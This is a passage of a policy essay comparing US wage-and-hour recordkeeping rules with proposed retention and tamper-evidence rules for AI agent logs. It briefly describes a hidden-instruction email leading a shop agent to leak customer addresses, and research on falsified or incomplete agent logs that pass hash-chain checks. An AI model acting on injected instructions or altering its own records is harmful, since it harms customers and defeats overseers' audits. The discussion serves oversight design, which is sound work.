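Section 516.9 lets an employer petition to keep records for a shorter period or in a different way. If the Division agrees and the employer then breaks a condition, the Division must give the employer a chance to comply before withdrawing permission. The Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement 1235-0018*, a 2023 filing on the paperwork that the FLSA requires, reports no petitions and counts one a year as a placeholder. Employers apparently find keeping payroll records for two or three years too small a burden to justify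 a petition, which the Department estimates would take an hour. An agency in charge of AI agent logs should expect more petitions, for instance from hospitals that would rather not store patients' conversations.

### Retention and the time to sue

Under the United States Code's *Statute of limitations* (2023), a worker has two years to sue for unpaid wages, or three if the violation was willful, meaning the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the possibility. The retention periods for records are also two and three years, which looks deliberate.

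The limitation periods for wage claims may explain how long employers must keep records, but the Department doesn't appear to have published its reason. The Wage and Hour Division issued *Fair labor standards. Regulations on records to be kept by employers* in November 1938, when the FLSA had no limitation period of its own. Courts borrowed the periods in state law, which varied widely. Congress set a uniform two-year period in May 1947, after a wave of lawsuits over back pay, and gave workers with older claims two years or the state's period, whichever was shorter. It added a third year for willful violations in 1966. The federal limitation periods therefore can't explain why employers first had to keep records. They could explain the current retention periods, since the present version of Part 516 dates from 1987.

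Another rule now discourages retention periods longer than three years. A federal agency that wants businesses to keep records for longer, other than a few categories such as tax and medical records, must explain the special circumstances to the White House budget office. This requirement is too recent to explain the FLSA periods, but it would apply to any agency that tried to set a longer period for agent logs. Congress could remove the need for an explanation by writing the period into the statute.

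Many employers keep everything for longer because some other rule requires it. The Texas Workforce Commission's *Recordkeeping* recommends keeping all wage and hour records for at least four years, since the state's unemployment tax rules require four years for payroll. New York requires employers to keep payroll records for six years, which is also how long workers there have to sue under state wage law.

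### A time card from January 2024

Suppose the packer worked the week of January 1 to 7, 2024, and her employer paid her on Friday, January 12. Courts generally count the limitation period from the payday when the employer should have paid the missing wages.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 7, 2024 | Last entry on the time card |
| January 12, 2024 | Payday, and last entry in the payroll record for the week |
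| January 7, 2026 | Employer may destroy the time card |
| January 12, 2026 | Time runs out for an ordinary claim |
| December 1, 2026 | She sues, alleging a willful violation |
| January 12, 2027 | Time would have run out for a willful claim, and the three years for the payroll record end |

When the worker sues, the employer must still have the payroll record with her hours for each day. If her complaint is that the employer paid her for 44 hours without overtime, that record is enough. If she instead says that software deducted an hour for lunch every day and she worked through it, the payroll record is not enough, because it contains only the total after the deduction. The start and stop times would show whether she ever clocked out for lunch, but the employer could legally have shredded them eleven months earlier.

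This is odd because, when a worker accuses the employer of knowingly breaking the law, the employer may discard the detailed record before the time to sue runs out. The shorter retention period doesn't quite cover ordinary claims either. It ends five days before the time to sue does, because the worker finishes the card before payday. The employer also may not hear about a lawsuit until weeks after the worker files it. A retention period should therefore be somewhat longer than the limitation period.

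US lending rules require lenders to keep consumer credit applications for 25 months, which was once a month longer than borrowers had to sue for discrimination. In 2010 Congress extended the time to sue from two years to five, but the retention period stayed at 25 months. A fixed retention period for agent logs will likewise need to be revisited when the time to sue changes.

### Working out a period for agents

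The wage rules suggest keeping agent logs for as long as people have to bring a claim, plus a few months for the claim to reach the company. If the limitation period starts when the victim discovers the harm, the retention period should also include the time people usually need to discover it. If the limitation period starts with the act, as it does for wages, no discovery time is added, because a late discovery leaves the victim less time to bring a claim.

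If a company's AI purchasing agent pays a supplier's $4,800 invoice twice, the annual audit might not catch the mistake until a year later. In California, the company generally has three years from discovering the mistake to sue for the money, so it needs to keep records for about four years. In New York, it generally has six years from the payment. In either state, it needs only the invoice, records of the two payments, and whatever approval the agent had.

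A biased hiring decision is harder to discover. A rejected applicant generally has 300 days to file a federal discrimination charge, or 180 in a state without its own enforcement agency. Federal rules require employers to keep applications and related records for a year, about two months longer than the 300-day deadline. California gives applicants three years to complain to the state's civil rights agency, and another year to sue once the agency gives permission.

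Few applicants know that software rejected them, though, and none can tell from one rejection that the software favors younger people. Derek Mobley sued Workday over its applicant screening software in February 2023, after more than a hundred rejections. In May 2025 a federal judge let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of people aged 40 and over whom the software had turned down since September 2020. By then, some of those rejections were more than four years old. A claim like this also depends on the results for everyone who applied, so saving only the files of people who complained would not be enough.

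A security breach can stay hidden for longer still. An email with a hidden instruction could make the shop's agent send each customer's address to an outside website. The federal computer crime statute lets victims sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage. In IBM's 2025 survey, breaches took an average of 241 days to find and contain, which suggests keeping logs for two years and eight months. Some breaches take much longer to find. Intruders entered the Starwood hotel chain's reservation system in July 2014, and Marriott, which had since bought the chain, found them in September 2018. A two-year deadline counted from that discovery would fall more than six years after the break-in.

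| Harm | Limitation period | Records needed for about |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate payment, California | 3 years from discovery | 4 years, if an annual audit finds it |
| Duplicate payment, New York | 6 years from payment | 6 years |
| Biased hiring, federal law | 300 days to file a charge | 1 year |
| Biased hiring, California | 3 years to complain, then 1 to sue | 4 years |
| Breach, federal computer crime law | 2 years from the act or discovery | 2 years 8 months on average, over 6 for Starwood |

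Keeping records for four years would cover most of these claims, but not all. The claims also need different amounts of detail. A few lines are enough to prove a double payment, but an investigator looking for a hidden instruction needs the full text of what the agent read, from the day the trouble started.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of US government officials. Microsoft suspected that the hackers got the key after an engineer's account was compromised in or after 2021, but couldn't confirm it because, under its retention policies, it no longer had the relevant logs.

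### Periods already in law

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, once those duties begin to apply. The text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, also requires "a period appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may still be in breach. Article 19 doesn't specify when the period starts, though the natural reading is the date of each log entry. Banks and other financial institutions that act as providers have to keep the logs with their other regulatory documentation, which can mean five years or more.

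Whether six months is enough depends on the country. Someone in Germany who suspects discrimination in hiring generally has two months after the rejection to make a written claim and three more to sue for compensation, so the logs should last just long enough. In France the same person has five years from discovering the discrimination. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold from December 9, 2026, generally allow three years from discovery and up to ten from the sale. The AI Act itself makes providers keep their technical documentation for ten years, so a court could have a thorough description of how a system was built but no record of what it did on the day in question.

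Companies also need to be able to retrieve the logs they keep. Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* draws on readiness assessments at about a dozen organizations. Most mid-sized companies had retention policies, but many couldn't show that the policies covered a particular AI system or that anybody knew how to retrieve its logs. The sample is small and comes from one consultant's clients, but the finding is plausible, and a regulator could test for the problem by asking a company to produce the logs of one old session.

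California has the rule closest to wage law. Since October 2025, it has required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years if the systems are used in hiring or other employment decisions. This data includes the systems' inputs and outputs, so the rule could cover most of the log of an agent that screens résumés. The four years start when the employer makes the record or the decision, whichever is later. That period equals the three years applicants have to file a complaint plus the one year they have to sue.

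German traffic law sets deadlines for deleting automated-driving data, whereas the FLSA sets only minimum periods for keeping records. A car with an automated driving system must record the time and position whenever control passes between the driver and the system, the system asks the driver to take over, or the system malfunctions. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. The longer period after an accident is a good idea, but it is slightly too short. Germany's usual three-year limitation period starts at the end of the year in which the victim learns of the claim, so someone hurt in January 2027 could sue until the end of 2030, about eleven months after the data had been deleted.

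China's Cybersecurity Law also requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. The American bills on agents, including the Stop Rogue AI Act and the AI AGENT Act, appear not to set a retention period. If a bill requires a record but sets no period, a company could show the user each action as it happens and delete the list that night.

### What AI companies keep by default

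Without a legal minimum, AI companies set their own retention periods and change them often. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic generally deleted prompts and answers within 30 days when business customers used their developer interfaces. Google kept them for 55 days to check for abuse of its Gemini models.

Consumer products kept data for much longer. Google's Gemini app stored conversations for 18 months unless the user changed the setting. Anthropic kept conversations for up to five years if the user allowed it to train models on them. OpenAI could keep deleted conversations and screenshots from Operator, a browsing agent it launched in early 2025, for up to 90 days. Some logs never reach the provider's archive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, saved its session records on the user's computer and deleted them after 30 days by default.

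The companies set these periods to suit their own needs, such as catching abuse and collecting training data. The business agents that move money and change records get the shortest periods, although an inspector would want their records kept longest. If a shop relied on its provider's copy, the records would often be gone by the time a customer had read her monthly bank statement and complained.

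Anthropic's policy also allowed it to keep the text of conversations that broke its usage rules for up to two years, and the scores from its safety checks on them for up to seven. So at least one large developer already sets different retention limits for bulky records and short ones.

### What three years of logs would cost

Companies will object that full logs are too big to keep. A heavy user of agents might run them 10,000 times a day, with each run producing 200,000 tokens of text, more than twice the average in the *Interlock* tests. At about four bytes per token, the logs would take up 8 gigabytes a day, or about 8.8 terabytes over three years.

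Amazon's standard cloud storage had a list price of $0.023 per gigabyte per month in 2025. At that price, storing three years of logs would cost the company about $200 a month. Amazon's cheapest archive, which takes hours to retrieve files, would cost about $9 a month. Backups and search indexes might multiply these costs several times, while compression would reduce them. The company would spend far more on running the model, $2,000 a day even at $1 per million tokens.

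Screenshots raise the cost of storage. An agent that operates a web browser might save 50 images per run at half a megabyte each. At 10,000 runs a day, that comes to 250 gigabytes a day, and after three years storage would cost about $6,000 a month. This is still modest compared with the cost of running the browsing sessions.

The FLSA offers a comparison, since the Department of Labor has to estimate how much paperwork the law causes. In its 2023 filing, the Department estimated a total of 1,105,833 hours a year, worth $51.3 million, for about 8 million employers. It assigned no hours to sections 516.5 and 516.6, on the grounds that they only determine how long employers keep records they already have. A later estimate in the Federal Register (2024) was 1,157,993 hours, but 344,000 of those came from a rule on salaried workers that a court struck down that November.

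The estimates are low because the Department counts only the extra work. It assumes that nine in ten employers would keep the same records anyway for tax and payroll, and that each of the others spends two minutes twice a month on one employee. That comes to 48 minutes a year, or about $37. A small shop whose agent ran 50 times a day would pay roughly $12 a year to store three years of full text logs at Amazon's standard price.

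When the Department proposed the rule on salaried workers in September 2023, employers' groups objected that its cost estimates for recordkeeping were too low. The Department replied in April 2024 that most employers already had systems for tracking hours and that the critics had offered no estimates of their own. An agency regulating AI agents couldn't yet say that most businesses already had the systems they needed. Agent frameworks need extra tooling to produce usable records, and a small business would still have to buy it, so the agency couldn't use the Department's estimate of zero start-up costs.

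The Department of Labor's *Fair Labor Standards Act Recordkeeping Requirements* (2021) put the burden at 3.6 million hours, but 72% of that was time for employers to read a new rule. If a recordkeeping law changed every year, businesses could spend more time reading the changes than complying with them. The certified payrolls that contractors on federally funded construction file each week take 10.6 million hours a year, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). That is about nine times the FLSA total, for one part of one industry. Letting companies keep their logs until an inspector asks for them should likewise take much less work than making them file everything.

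So the cost of storage is a weak objection to keeping full logs, at least for text. The expensive parts are building the logging software, searching the logs and securing them. A better reason to delete a full log is that it contains private material. Thieves and litigants can get that material for as long as the log exists, and data protection law may forbid the company to keep it.

### Full logs for a year, summaries for four

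Wage law requires employers to keep daily totals for longer than clock times. An agent law could likewise require companies to keep full logs for one year and a summary of each action for four. The summary would record the facts that determine whether the action was authorized, which for a refund would include the limit, the amount and the approval. At about a kilobyte each, summaries of 10,000 refunds a day would take up about 15 gigabytes over four years, which fits on a phone.

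One year is long enough for the annual audit, the 300-day window for a federal hiring charge and the detection of an average breach. Records of sessions in which the agent only read or summarized information could be deleted sooner, perhaps after 90 days, as long as the company kept a basic record of which confidential sources the agent had opened. Four years is long enough for the California claims and most duplicate payments. It would be too short for some New York claims and for a breach that took as long to detect as Starwood's, but that seems acceptable, because holding everyone's data for seven years to catch a few extra cases would also do harm.

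The US government has used a similar split for its own computers. In 2021, after Russian hackers had spent months inside federal networks, the White House budget office told agencies to keep most security logs immediately searchable for 12 months and archived for another 18. It required agencies to keep full copies of network traffic, which are huge and include the content of messages, for only 72 hours.

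If the first period is short, records can be erased before anyone saves them, as has happened in aviation. Many cockpit voice recorders keep only the last two hours. When a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody switched off the recorder in time after the landing, and it recorded over the accident. Congress has since required new airliners to have recorders that keep 25 hours.

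Once the full log is deleted, nobody can check the summary against it, just as nobody can check the packer's daily total against a shredded time card. If the model wrote the summary, the only surviving account of the session could be false. Ordinary software should therefore build the summary from the tool calls and their results, and inspectors should compare a few summaries with the full logs while both exist.

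No one can foresee every question that will matter in three years, either. Companies could guard against this by picking one session in a hundred at random and keeping its full log for all four years. For the company with 10,000 runs a day, that would preserve about 146,000 sessions in some 117 gigabytes. A fault that affected one session in a thousand would appear in the sample about 146 times, but one that affected a single customer would almost certainly not appear. The privacy problem would also remain for the people whose sessions were sampled.

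Investigators who want to re-run a session also need the same model version, and providers retire old ones, sometimes within a year or two. The rule for pay rate tables would help here too, if the retention period for each version started on the last day the company used it. The shop can't comply by itself, so the duty would have to fall on the provider. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the models it has publicly released for as long as the company exists, but it didn't promise to make them available to inspectors.

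Retention periods need an exception for disputes. A legal hold is an instruction to stop the normal deletion of records because somebody may need them as evidence. American courts expect companies to impose one once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Sections 516.5 and 516.6 don't include this requirement, but the California hiring rules require an employer that learns of a complaint to keep the relevant records until the case is over. A logging law should be equally explicit, and should start the hold when the company receives a complaint or an inspector's notice, or discovers a serious incident itself.

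The hold has to cover more than the one bad session. If the returns agent sent $130 to a stranger, the investigator will want that day's settings, other refunds by the same software version, and any earlier session in which the agent read the same hidden instruction. The provider and the payment service may have copies that are about to expire, so the shop should have to notify them within a day or two. But a hold on every session of every customer would repeat the problem with the ChatGPT order. A sensible default would cover sessions with the same version and the same type of action, and a court or the regulator could widen it.

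A hold can save only the records a company still has. If companies delete full logs after 30 days, many complaints will arrive too late for a hold to help. If they keep the logs for a year, most complaints should arrive in time, but that is a guess, because nobody seems to have measured how long people take to notice an agent's mistakes. Congress could therefore set one year and four years as starting values in the statute and let an agency change them once it has seen a few thousand complaints.

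## How records are protected from alteration

An employer can alter a time card and still keep it for the required two years. The FLSA leaves the record with the employer, who would owe more money if the hours were higher, and Part 516 doesn't require a history of edits. If a supervisor cuts a packer's 44 hours to 40, no federal wage rule makes the employer record who made the change, when or why. The duty to keep original time cards should preserve the first version, but regulators wrote it for paper records, on which alterations tend to show.

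### Edited timesheets

Tippett, Alexander and Eigen (2017), in *When Timekeeping Software Undermines Compliance*, examined thirteen timekeeping programs, including widely used ones from ADP and Kronos. They relied on the makers' websites and YouTube demonstrations because the programs were expensive and the free-trial terms seemed to rule out research. These sources could show which features existed, but not which were default settings or how often supervisors misused them. The programs were not a random sample.

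In mainstream timekeeping programs, a supervisor could change a worker's hours and send the result straight to payroll, apparently without telling the worker. One program's maker advertised a slider for dragging the start and stop times. Another program had a command that replaced all of a worker's clock times with the scheduled ones. A training video for a third listed "unapproved - late punch" among the reasons for an edit, although employers have to pay for unapproved work too. At least one program kept the original times in its database, although they appeared overwritten on the screen.

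In programs sold to defense contractors, by contrast, a supervisor could approve or reject a timesheet, but only the worker could change it. Under the Defense Department's audit manual, auditors should look for a trail of all original entries and later changes, with a reason for each change. The department wants this trail because contractors bill it for labor and might inflate the hours. Protection for workers is a by-product. Recording the changes seems to take little extra work, since one software maker estimated that users modified fewer than 5% of timesheets.

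The reasons for edits matter because totals can mislead. Tippett and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an employer whose supervisors made several thousand edits that added an average of ten minutes each. Although that looks generous, the edits might have added time where workers forgot to clock in and removed it wherever the supervisor had a choice.

Software can also reduce recorded hours without anyone editing a timesheet. Tippett's *How Employers Profit from Digital Wage Theft Under the FLSA* describes 330 lawsuits over supervisors' edits, rounding and automatic deductions for breaks. Rounding and automatic deductions are settings that apply to everyone, and Tippett (2018) estimated elsewhere that together they could take up to 44 minutes a day from a worker, worth $1,382 a year at the federal minimum wage. The lawsuits show that these features caused disputes, but not how common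 the practices are.

An agent's logging software has similar settings. It might cut off long replies from tools or skip failed requests, and an edit history wouldn't show this because nobody edited anything. Tippett and colleagues recommended that employers be able to produce a report of every automatic rule that affects a timesheet. A law on agent logs should likewise make companies record their logging settings and the date of each change. The provider should share this duty because it writes the software. The FLSA puts the whole duty on the employer, and Tippett, in *The HR Software Loophole*, argues that software makers therefore have little incentive to prevent harm.

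Agent logs are easier to protect than timesheets in one respect. People forget to clock out, so employers have to be able to correct their hours. Automatic logging avoids this problem, so a law could forbid companies to change log entries and require them to add any correction as a new entry. The main exception would be removing personal data.

### The truck logging mandate

American trucking provides the closest test of replacing time records that workers write themselves with automatic ones. Federal rules generally limit truck drivers to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day. Up to 20% of US bus and large truck crashes involve tired drivers, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020). For decades, drivers recorded their own hours on paper. Many are paid by the mile, which gave them a reason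 to record fewer hours than they drove.

*Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents*, a Department of Transportation rule published in the Federal Register in 2015, requires most drivers who had kept paper logs to use a device connected to the engine, which records driving time whenever the truck moves. Drivers still enter other work, such as loading, themselves. A trucking company can propose a correction, but the driver has to confirm it, and the device keeps the original entry. In general, nobody can shorten the driving time the device recorded. Companies must also keep supporting documents, such as delivery and fuel receipts, for inspectors to compare with the log. The requirement began in December 2017, and strict enforcement followed in April 2018.

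In an early government study of 11 carriers, reported by Heavy Duty Trucking, trucks with electronic logs had a 53% lower rate of driving-hours violations and an 11.7% lower crash rate. But these carriers had installed the devices voluntarily, and most were large, so they may have been more careful to begin with. The department forecast that a mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

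Scott, Balthrop and Miller later studied what happened when the devices became compulsory. They compared small carriers with large ones, according to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Truck crashes increase after ELD mandate, study finds*. Most large carriers already had the devices, so the mandate changed little for them. Any change in crashes caused by bad weather or heavier traffic should have appeared in both groups.

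Compliance with the hours rules improved a lot. The most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the mandate began and by more than 50% under strict enforcement, according to the researchers' own account, MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*. At single-truck carriers, hours violations fell by 43%, but unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding, rose by 26%, according to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that crashes rose by 11.6% for single-truck carriers and by 9% for those with 2 to 20 trucks. Balthrop attributes the increases to drivers trying to cover the same distance in less time once they could no longer hide extra hours.

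The rise in crashes is less certain than the fall in hours violations. According to Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn't reduced crashes, study reveals*, weekly truck crashes averaged 1,717 before the mandate, 1,912 under light enforcement and 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran from December to March, so winter roads probably account for some of the peak. The totals therefore show neither the promised improvement nor a lasting increase, and the finding of an increase holds only if large carriers are a fair comparison. An analyst in CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* found that speeding violations had fallen, perhaps because many of the devices also let companies monitor speed. Other critics wanted a count of the crashes the mandate was meant to reduce, those caused by fatigue.

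The mandate suggests that automatic logs make people follow the rule being logged but may not achieve the rule's purpose. If a law required shops to log a manager's approval for every refund over $100, the logs would soon be full of approvals, some from a manager who clicks "yes" 200 times an hour. To detect this, an inspector would need to know how long the manager had each request open or how often she refused one.

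Automatic logs also don't prevent all cheating. A driver can log in under a colleague's name or disconnect the device. Overdrive's *ELD tampering officially an out-of-service violation* (2026) reports that tampering is common enough that inspectors now have a separate category for it. But the truck's device has an advantage over most agent logs because it gets its data from the engine rather than from the driver. Agent logs are automatic too, but the software that runs the agent usually writes them.

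### SEC Rule 17a-4

Securities law is much stricter than wage law about changes to records. SEC Rule 17a-4 specifies which records US brokerages must preserve and for how long. From 1997, a brokerage that stored them electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM, for "write once, read many". At first, brokerages had to use optical disks. The SEC later accepted ordinary disks with software that blocks changes until the retention period ends, but it did not accept systems that only restrict who can make changes.

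Since January 2023, brokerages have been able to use an audit trail instead. The system must record every change and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also keep enough information to recreate the original record. Brokerages had asked for this option because many ran their business on one system and kept a WORM copy only for the SEC.

If the packer's supervisor changed her Friday hours from eight to four, the WORM option would keep the eight-hour record and add the four-hour entry as a new record. Under the audit-trail option, the timesheet would show four hours, but the system would also keep the original eight, the supervisor's name and the time of the change. An inspector could find the edit in either case.

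Either the audit-trail option or write-once, read-many (WORM) storage would work for agent logs with some adjustment. The audit-trail option covers only final records, so a company could evade it by calling a log a draft until somebody had reviewed it. A logging law should therefore treat each entry as final once the software writes it. WORM storage would keep a customer's diagnosis readable for as long as the refund amount, unless the company encrypted the private text and later destroyed the key.

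### A hash chain with three entries

A hash chain makes changes visible without special storage. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a piece of data, and in a chain each entry's code also depends on the code before it. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, but a toy version shows the principle. It multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the entry's refund in dollars, and keeps the last two digits. For the first entry, the previous code is zero.

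Suppose the returns agent makes three refunds, of $48, $130 and $20. The shop later changes the record of the second to $100 to hide that it was over the limit.

| Entry | Original refund | Original code | Refund after the change | Code that fits the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48 | 48 | $48 | 48 |
| 2 | $130 | 66 | $100 | 36 |
| 3 | $20 | 82 | $20 | 72 |

1. If the shop changes only the amount, an inspector who repeats the calculation for entry 2 gets 7 × 48 + 100 = 436, so the code should be 36. The log has 66.
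2. If the shop also replaces 66 with 36, entry 3 no longer fits. The inspector gets 7 × 36 + 20 = 272, so the code should be 72, but the log has 82.
3. If the shop replaces 82 with 72 as well, every code fits, and an inspector who has only the log can't detect the change.
4. If someone outside the shop wrote down 82 on the day of the refunds, the inspector can see that the chain now ends in 72, so something in it has changed.

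The toy rule would be useless in practice, because a $30 refund gives the same code as a $130 refund. SHA-256 produces 256-bit codes and is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same code.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a full-size version by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught edits and deletions at nine of them, but missed those to the last event because no later entry depended on it. When they also sealed the events in batches of 100, they caught all ten. However, a second, conflicting version of the log passed every internal check, and they could expose it only by comparing it with codes published elsewhere.

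An operator can also delete private material without breaking a hash chain. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, the chain covers each decision and a hash of the content rather than the content itself. The operator can erase old content when the retention period ends, and an inspector can still check that nobody has altered the list of decisions.

### What a valid chain leaves open

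A hash chain protects an entry only from the moment the software writes it. If the returns agent's software never logs the $130 refund, the chain links the $48 entry directly to the $20 entry and every code still matches. If the software writes that a manager approved the refund when nobody did, the chain protects that false entry from later changes.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a hash chain can fail to detect records that were false when written. They added a hash chain to the log of a coding agent called aider, then made aider's software write false records. The software left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in 14 others. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

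Logs can be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three at once, the software rejected the message and logged neither the message nor the rejection. Faults like this affected 19 of 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but were much rarer in the other agents. Of the 365 unaltered records in the study, 33 would have misled a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

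An inspector who relies on carefully reading a log will miss most skillful changes. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and people whether anyone had altered them. Two of the models noticed 49% of the altered records. A third caught 85% but also flagged 42% of the unaltered ones. A panel of people caught 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

Zhao gives a general argument for why better analysis of the same log can't help. Suppose an agent sent two emails in March, both with permission. If it had also sent a third without permission and left it out of the log, the log would be identical. Any method that reads only the log would therefore reach the same conclusion in both cases and be wrong in one of them. So a company can't use its own log alone to prove that its agent followed the rules, however well it protects the log. The log can still help prove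 a violation, because one unauthorized email is enough.

### A separate logger, a checkpoint and a second record

The right protection depends on who might tamper with the records. If the agent itself might, perhaps because an attacker has taken control of it, the company should run the logger separately and give the agent no permission to change the logs. This works best if the agent can reach its tools only through the logger. For example, a gateway that passes requests on to the payment service can record every refund the agent makes through it, while software that relies on the agent's own reports can miss some.

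A separate logger gives much less protection against the company. The shop's returns manager may have no access to it, but the shop's owner can tell the IT department to change it. The shop therefore needs to deposit a checkpoint, such as the 82 in the example, with somebody it doesn't control. A real checkpoint is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing about customers. The government could collect checkpoints without taking on the risks of holding everybody's logs. If a million companies each sent one a day, the checkpoints would take up about 12 gigabytes a year.

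A company can still rewrite any entries made since it last sent a checkpoint outside the company. With daily checkpoints, a shop has up to a day to hide a bad refund. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that a company could also delay a checkpoint deliberately. Someone therefore has to notice when one fails to arrive. Hourly checkpoints would be reasonable for agents that move money.

Neither remedy can show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. To check that, an inspector needs a second record from a different source and should look for entries that appear in only one of them. If the payment service has three refunds and the log has two, the log is probably missing one. If the log has a refund that the payment service never made, the entry is false or the payment failed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* gives an invented example of a similar check, in which a trading agent's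 records show 3,000 shares and the broker's statement shows 2,800.

Dai and colleagues measured how well such comparisons work. They kept a ledger of everything that passed between the agent's software and the model, and of the programs the agent ran. A program compared this ledger with the agent's own log, using rules fixed before the runs. It found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. On logs from five agents with different formats, it found 109 of 115 alterations. The agents did short coding tasks in a test environment, so the results may be worse for an agent that works for days across a dozen outside services.

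When Dai and colleagues gave AI models the ledger as a second record to read, the models were no better at naming the fault in a run. A logging law should therefore require companies to compare the two records with software and keep the result.

A mismatch also doesn't show who was responsible. In Zhao's teaching case, a mail server lists four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, or a person may have used the same account. If the agent had its own credential, the mail server's record would be much better evidence of who sent the fourth email.

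A payment service has no second record of some actions, such as refunds the agent refused or files it read. The model provider may have a record of them, and in Dai and colleagues' tests, the provider's stored copies matched the ledger exactly. A zero-retention contract would remove that source, so the company using the agent would need its own gateway for both model requests and tool calls.

### The added delay

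Protecting a log from alteration takes very little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured a median of 48 microseconds per event with hash chaining and sealed batches, compared with 20 for a plain log. *Auditable Agents* reports on Aegis, a gateway that takes longer because it does far more work. It checks each tool call against the company's policy before letting it through, then writes a signed, hash-chained record.

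| System | Median time per action | One action in 100 took longer than |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0.02 milliseconds | 0.03 milliseconds |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | 0.05 milliseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Aegis | 8.3 milliseconds | 23.1 milliseconds |

The occasional longer delay in *Agent Flight Recorder* comes from sealing and signing a batch. The figures for that system and the plain log are mostly from simulated work, while those for Aegis cover 1,000 consecutive calls. Agents in the *Interlock* tests made an average of 42 tool calls. For that many calls, Aegis would add about a third of a second to a task that probably takes minutes. A bigger problem is that Aegis wrongly stopped or flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but its policy checks caused those errors, so they would not affect a system that only kept records.

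Bindschaedler and colleagues published their checkpoints on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They estimated that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a network built on top of Ethereum and about $6,900 on Ethereum itself. They see it as useful mainly when two companies haven't agreed on a neutral party to hold the checkpoints. A law could name that party, which would make the blockchain unnecessary.

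### What the law and the draft standards require

Other rules besides Rule 17a-4 protect records from alteration. Since 1997, the Food and Drug Administration's rules on electronic records have required companies such as drug makers to keep time-stamped audit trails and to ensure that changes do not obscure earlier entries. The truck logging rule forbids carriers from altering or erasing the original data. EU rules require investment firms to store records so that a supervisor can see each correction and what the record contained before it. These rules specify a result and mostly let the company choose the technique. That approach is sensible for agent logs too, because a statute that required a particular hash function could soon be out of date.

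The EU's AI Act is weaker on this point because Article 12 does not mention tamper evidence. The Act's separate cybersecurity requirement might cover an outsider who breaks in and changes the log, but it is poorly suited to a company that edits its own log. The IETF's AIMS draft requires tamper-evident audit records, but as Zhao points out, an internet draft creates no legal duty. In the United States, the Stop Rogue AI Act would reportedly lead to standards for "tamper-proof" logs, although none of these techniques can make a log tamper-proof.

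The two draft standards on AI logging may fill some of the gap in Europe. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final-draft voting stage on August 28, 2026, according to Zhao. National standards bodies normally have eight weeks to vote, and only minor corrections are allowed afterwards, so its content is probably settled. The European one, prEN 18229-1, was still "Under Approval" on September 29. Zhao could not read either draft, so it is unclear whether either requires tamper evidence or a second record.

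The European standard could matter more than the wording of Article 12. If the European Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. If the standard requires only that a system record certain events, a provider could get that presumption even though its customers keep their logs in a database that any administrator can edit. The Commission can still ask for changes or withhold the reference.

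## What happens when records are missing or false

An inspector who finds a break in a hash chain knows that somebody changed the log, but may never learn what the original entry was. Someone has to bear the risk of that uncertainty. If workers lost every claim they couldn't document, an employer who owed overtime would do best to keep no records at all. In 1946 the US Supreme Court removed much of that advantage through burden shifting, which moves the duty to prove a fact to the other side, in this case the employer who failed to keep records. Congress has done little to punish employers for failing to keep them.

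### The pottery workers' rule

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery Co.* (1946), a case about a Michigan factory a quarter of a mile long. Employees clocked in during the 14 minutes before each shift, walked to their benches, and put on aprons, taped their arms or sharpened tools. The company paid them only from the start of the shift. Its time clocks recorded when they arrived, but nobody recorded how long they spent walking and preparing. An appeals court threw out the workers' claim, partly because they could offer only an estimated average of the unpaid time.

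The Supreme Court found that standard too strict. Employers have the legal duty to keep records and are in a position to know the facts. Sending workers away with nothing would "place a premium on an employer's failure to keep proper records". The Court set out these steps for cases in which the employer's records are inadequate:

1. The worker proves that she did work for which the employer didn't properly pay her.
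2. She produces enough evidence to show how much work "as a matter of just and reasonable inference".
3. The employer must then produce evidence of the precise amount, or evidence that her estimate is unreasonable.
4. If it can't, the court may award her the money even though the figure is only approximate.

Suppose an employer pays a shop assistant $15 an hour for 40 hours a week and keeps no time records. She testifies that she worked 50 hours a week for 60 weeks, from 8:00 to 7:00 with an hour for lunch, and a coworker confirms it. Her unpaid overtime is 10 hours × $22.50 × 60 weeks = $13,500. If the employer replies only that this sounds too high, the court can award the full amount. If he produces alarm records showing that the shop closed at 6:00 two days a week, the estimate drops to 48 hours a week and the award to $10,800.

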